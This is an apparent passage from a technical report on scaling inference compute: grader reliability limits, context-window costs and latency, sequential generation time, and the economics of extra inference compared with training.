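A learned grader, a model trained to judge answers, can do better than voting, but the benefit depends on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared the two on problems where 32 attempts had produced both right and wrong answers. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the grader cut the error rate from 24.7% to 3.1%. On GSM8K, the grader was right 76.5% of the time and voting 75.4%. The grader did worse than voting on GSM8K problems where most attempts were right (92.7% compared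 with 99.7%), but better where right answers were in the minority.

Even a good grader limits the value of further attempts if it sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose the software submits the first attempt that the grader accepts. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that the grader accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then with unlimited attempts

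chance that the submitted answer is right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a grader accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and 1% of attempts are right, the limit on accuracy is about 50%. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, the limit falls to 9%, so the same grader is far less useful on harder problems. A grader that accepted only 0.001% of wrong answers would raise it to 99%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that an imperfect grader works almost as well as a perfect one when there are few attempts, and that the limit appears only with many. A small trial could therefore make a large search look more promising than it is.

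Having a grader judge the same answer more times may not help, because it can make the same mistake each time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a language model judged mathematical proofs by repeated votes, with a threshold that rejected at most 5% of correct proofs. On the Putnam100 set, it caught 41.4% of the flawed proofs with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64.

Proof-checking software almost never accepts an invalid proof, so the formula sets practically no limit, and enough independent attempts would find even a proof that a model very rarely produces. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. Such reliable checking is a special advantage of mathematics and some kinds of programming, and it helps explain why heavy spending has produced its most striking results there.

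In practice, attempts are rarely independent. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled software, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 96%. The model evidently had almost no chance on many tasks, so a few more attempts at those would mostly be wasted.

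Splitting a budget among several attempts also leaves less for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting the ten as a success if any was right. The short runs raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. For the three newest models, the ten short runs did worse than the long one on FrontierMath, even under this scoring.

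### Context, notes and teams

The leading models can now process about a million tokens of text at once, a limit called the context window. Longer runs depend on compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues' software compacted the text whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, so their rising curves show that models can make progress despite compaction.

A summary may leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed, and the agent may then try that fix again. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced notes that the agent keeps from one context window to the next, along with a search function for the earlier text. OpenAI did not say how much these additions improve results, but it did report better recall within a single window. On a test of finding one of eight similar passages in 512,000 to 1 million tokens of text, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%.

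Using the whole window is expensive because an agent rereads it at every turn. Epoch AI calculated that a Claude Opus 5 turn adding 1,000 tokens and writing another 1,000 costs about $0.08 with 100,000 tokens of stored text. With 900,000, it would cost about $0.48, or $48 over 100 such turns. OpenAI's prices go up for requests above 272,000 tokens, and its Codex agent normally compacts the text before reaching that point.

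Models also take longer to read long contexts. In September 2026 Epoch AI measured the delay before a model's first token of output, for texts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. With Claude Sonnet 5, each additional 10,000 tokens added about 0.13 seconds at any length. With GPT-5.6 Sol, each additional 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds at 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million. The likely cause of this growing delay is full attention, in which the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the length. Sonnet's nearly constant increase suggests that Anthropic relies much less on full attention.

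If the same trends continued to 10 million tokens, Sol would take about 19 minutes to begin its answer and Sonnet about 2 minutes. Epoch AI presents such figures as a stress test, because no measurement goes beyond a million tokens and developers can change the design. OpenAI may already have changed its design. The part of the delay that grows with the square of the length was 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol.

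Much longer contexts might let a model learn a job while doing it, without changing its parameters. Epoch AI has considered contexts of 10 billion tokens. At Sonnet's measured rate, reading that much text once would take about 36 hours, and a model with full attention would need far longer.

A team of agents avoids part of this problem because each agent has its own context window. But a bigger team is not always better. Wang and colleagues found that ten small teams outperformed one large one.

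### Steps that must run in sequence

Writing is far slower than reading, because a model generates its tokens one after another. At maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes about 45 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis. At that speed and $50 per million tokens, one unbroken chain of reasoning would take:

| Tokens written | Time | Cost of writing |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37 minutes | $5 |
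| 1 million | 6 hours | $50 |
| 10 million | 2.6 days | $500 |
| 100 million | 26 days | $5,000 |
| 1 billion | 8.5 months | $50,000 |

These costs exclude the tokens a model reads, which can add a lot for agents. Even so, a company with a valuable problem would probably find the wait unacceptable long before the cost. OpenAI's fast mode could at most halve the times. AISI's test budgets are not directly comparable with this table because they count tokens the model reads as well as those it writes.

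Parallel agents shorten the wait only if the work divides. If a fraction s of the steps must run in sequence and n agents share the rest equally, then by Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing,

time with n agents = time with one agent × [s + (1 − s)/n]

If a tenth of the steps had to run in sequence, 100 agents would finish the billion-token job in about 28 days, and adding more agents could not bring that below 26. A search over many independent ideas divides well among agents, unlike a long argument in which each step depends on the last or a series of experiments in which each must finish before the next can start.

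Waiting also matters for ordinary requests. Artificial Analysis found that Astra starts its answer after about 3 seconds at low effort and 200 seconds at maximum effort. A programmer who leaves an agent to work may not mind, but a customer in a conversation probably will.

### One-off and recurring costs

Unlike the cost of training, the cost of inference returns with every request. Whether to use ten times more compute on a request therefore depends on what a better answer is worth:

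increase in chance of success × value of success > 9 × original cost

Suppose a routine request costs $1 and already succeeds 90% of the time. Even if ten times as much compute raised the success rate to 100%, the extra $9 would be worthwhile only if a success were worth more than $90. A company that spent the extra $9 on each of a million such requests a day would spend an additional $9 million daily. In a chip shortage like that of 2026, it would probably also have to turn customers away.

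Suppose a search for the solution to an open problem costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of success, and that ten times as much compute would raise the chance to 25%. The extra $900,000 is worthwhile if a solution is worth more than $6 million. That is a lot for most theorems, but not for a successful drug or a much faster algorithm that runs in every data centre. The developer also needs to find the solution only once.

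Long professional tasks fall between these cases. At Astra's prices, an average mix of stored, new and written tokens costs $7.70 per million, so AISI's budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens would cost about $19 and $385. The best models could handle tasks that take a person 2 hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger one, which works out to about $10 and $28 per hour of human work. AISI tested other models, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a much larger budget can still cost less than a skilled person.

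The cost eventually rises quickly. When a score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as in OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1, each equal gain takes a constant multiple of the compute needed for the last one. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warned that many people had misread such charts and been too impressed. Falling prices soften the effect. At the rates of decline Epoch AI estimates, a budget ten times too expensive today could be affordable within about a year and a half.

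Extra inference is a poor substitute for training when a model has many users. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer that trains with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference for the same performance. If the full training run costs T and inference over the model's life costs D, the smaller run saves 0.9T on training but adds 24D in inference. This lowers the total cost only if D is less than about 4% of T, which could be true of a model built for a few special searches but not of a popular product. The factor of 25 also varies, because larger models gain more from each additional token on hard, long tasks.

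A developer can turn some recurring costs into one-off costs by having a model work at length on a set of tasks, then training the next model on the results. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this inference during training. If the next model learns to give similar answers directly, customers get much of the benefit without paying for a long search on every request.
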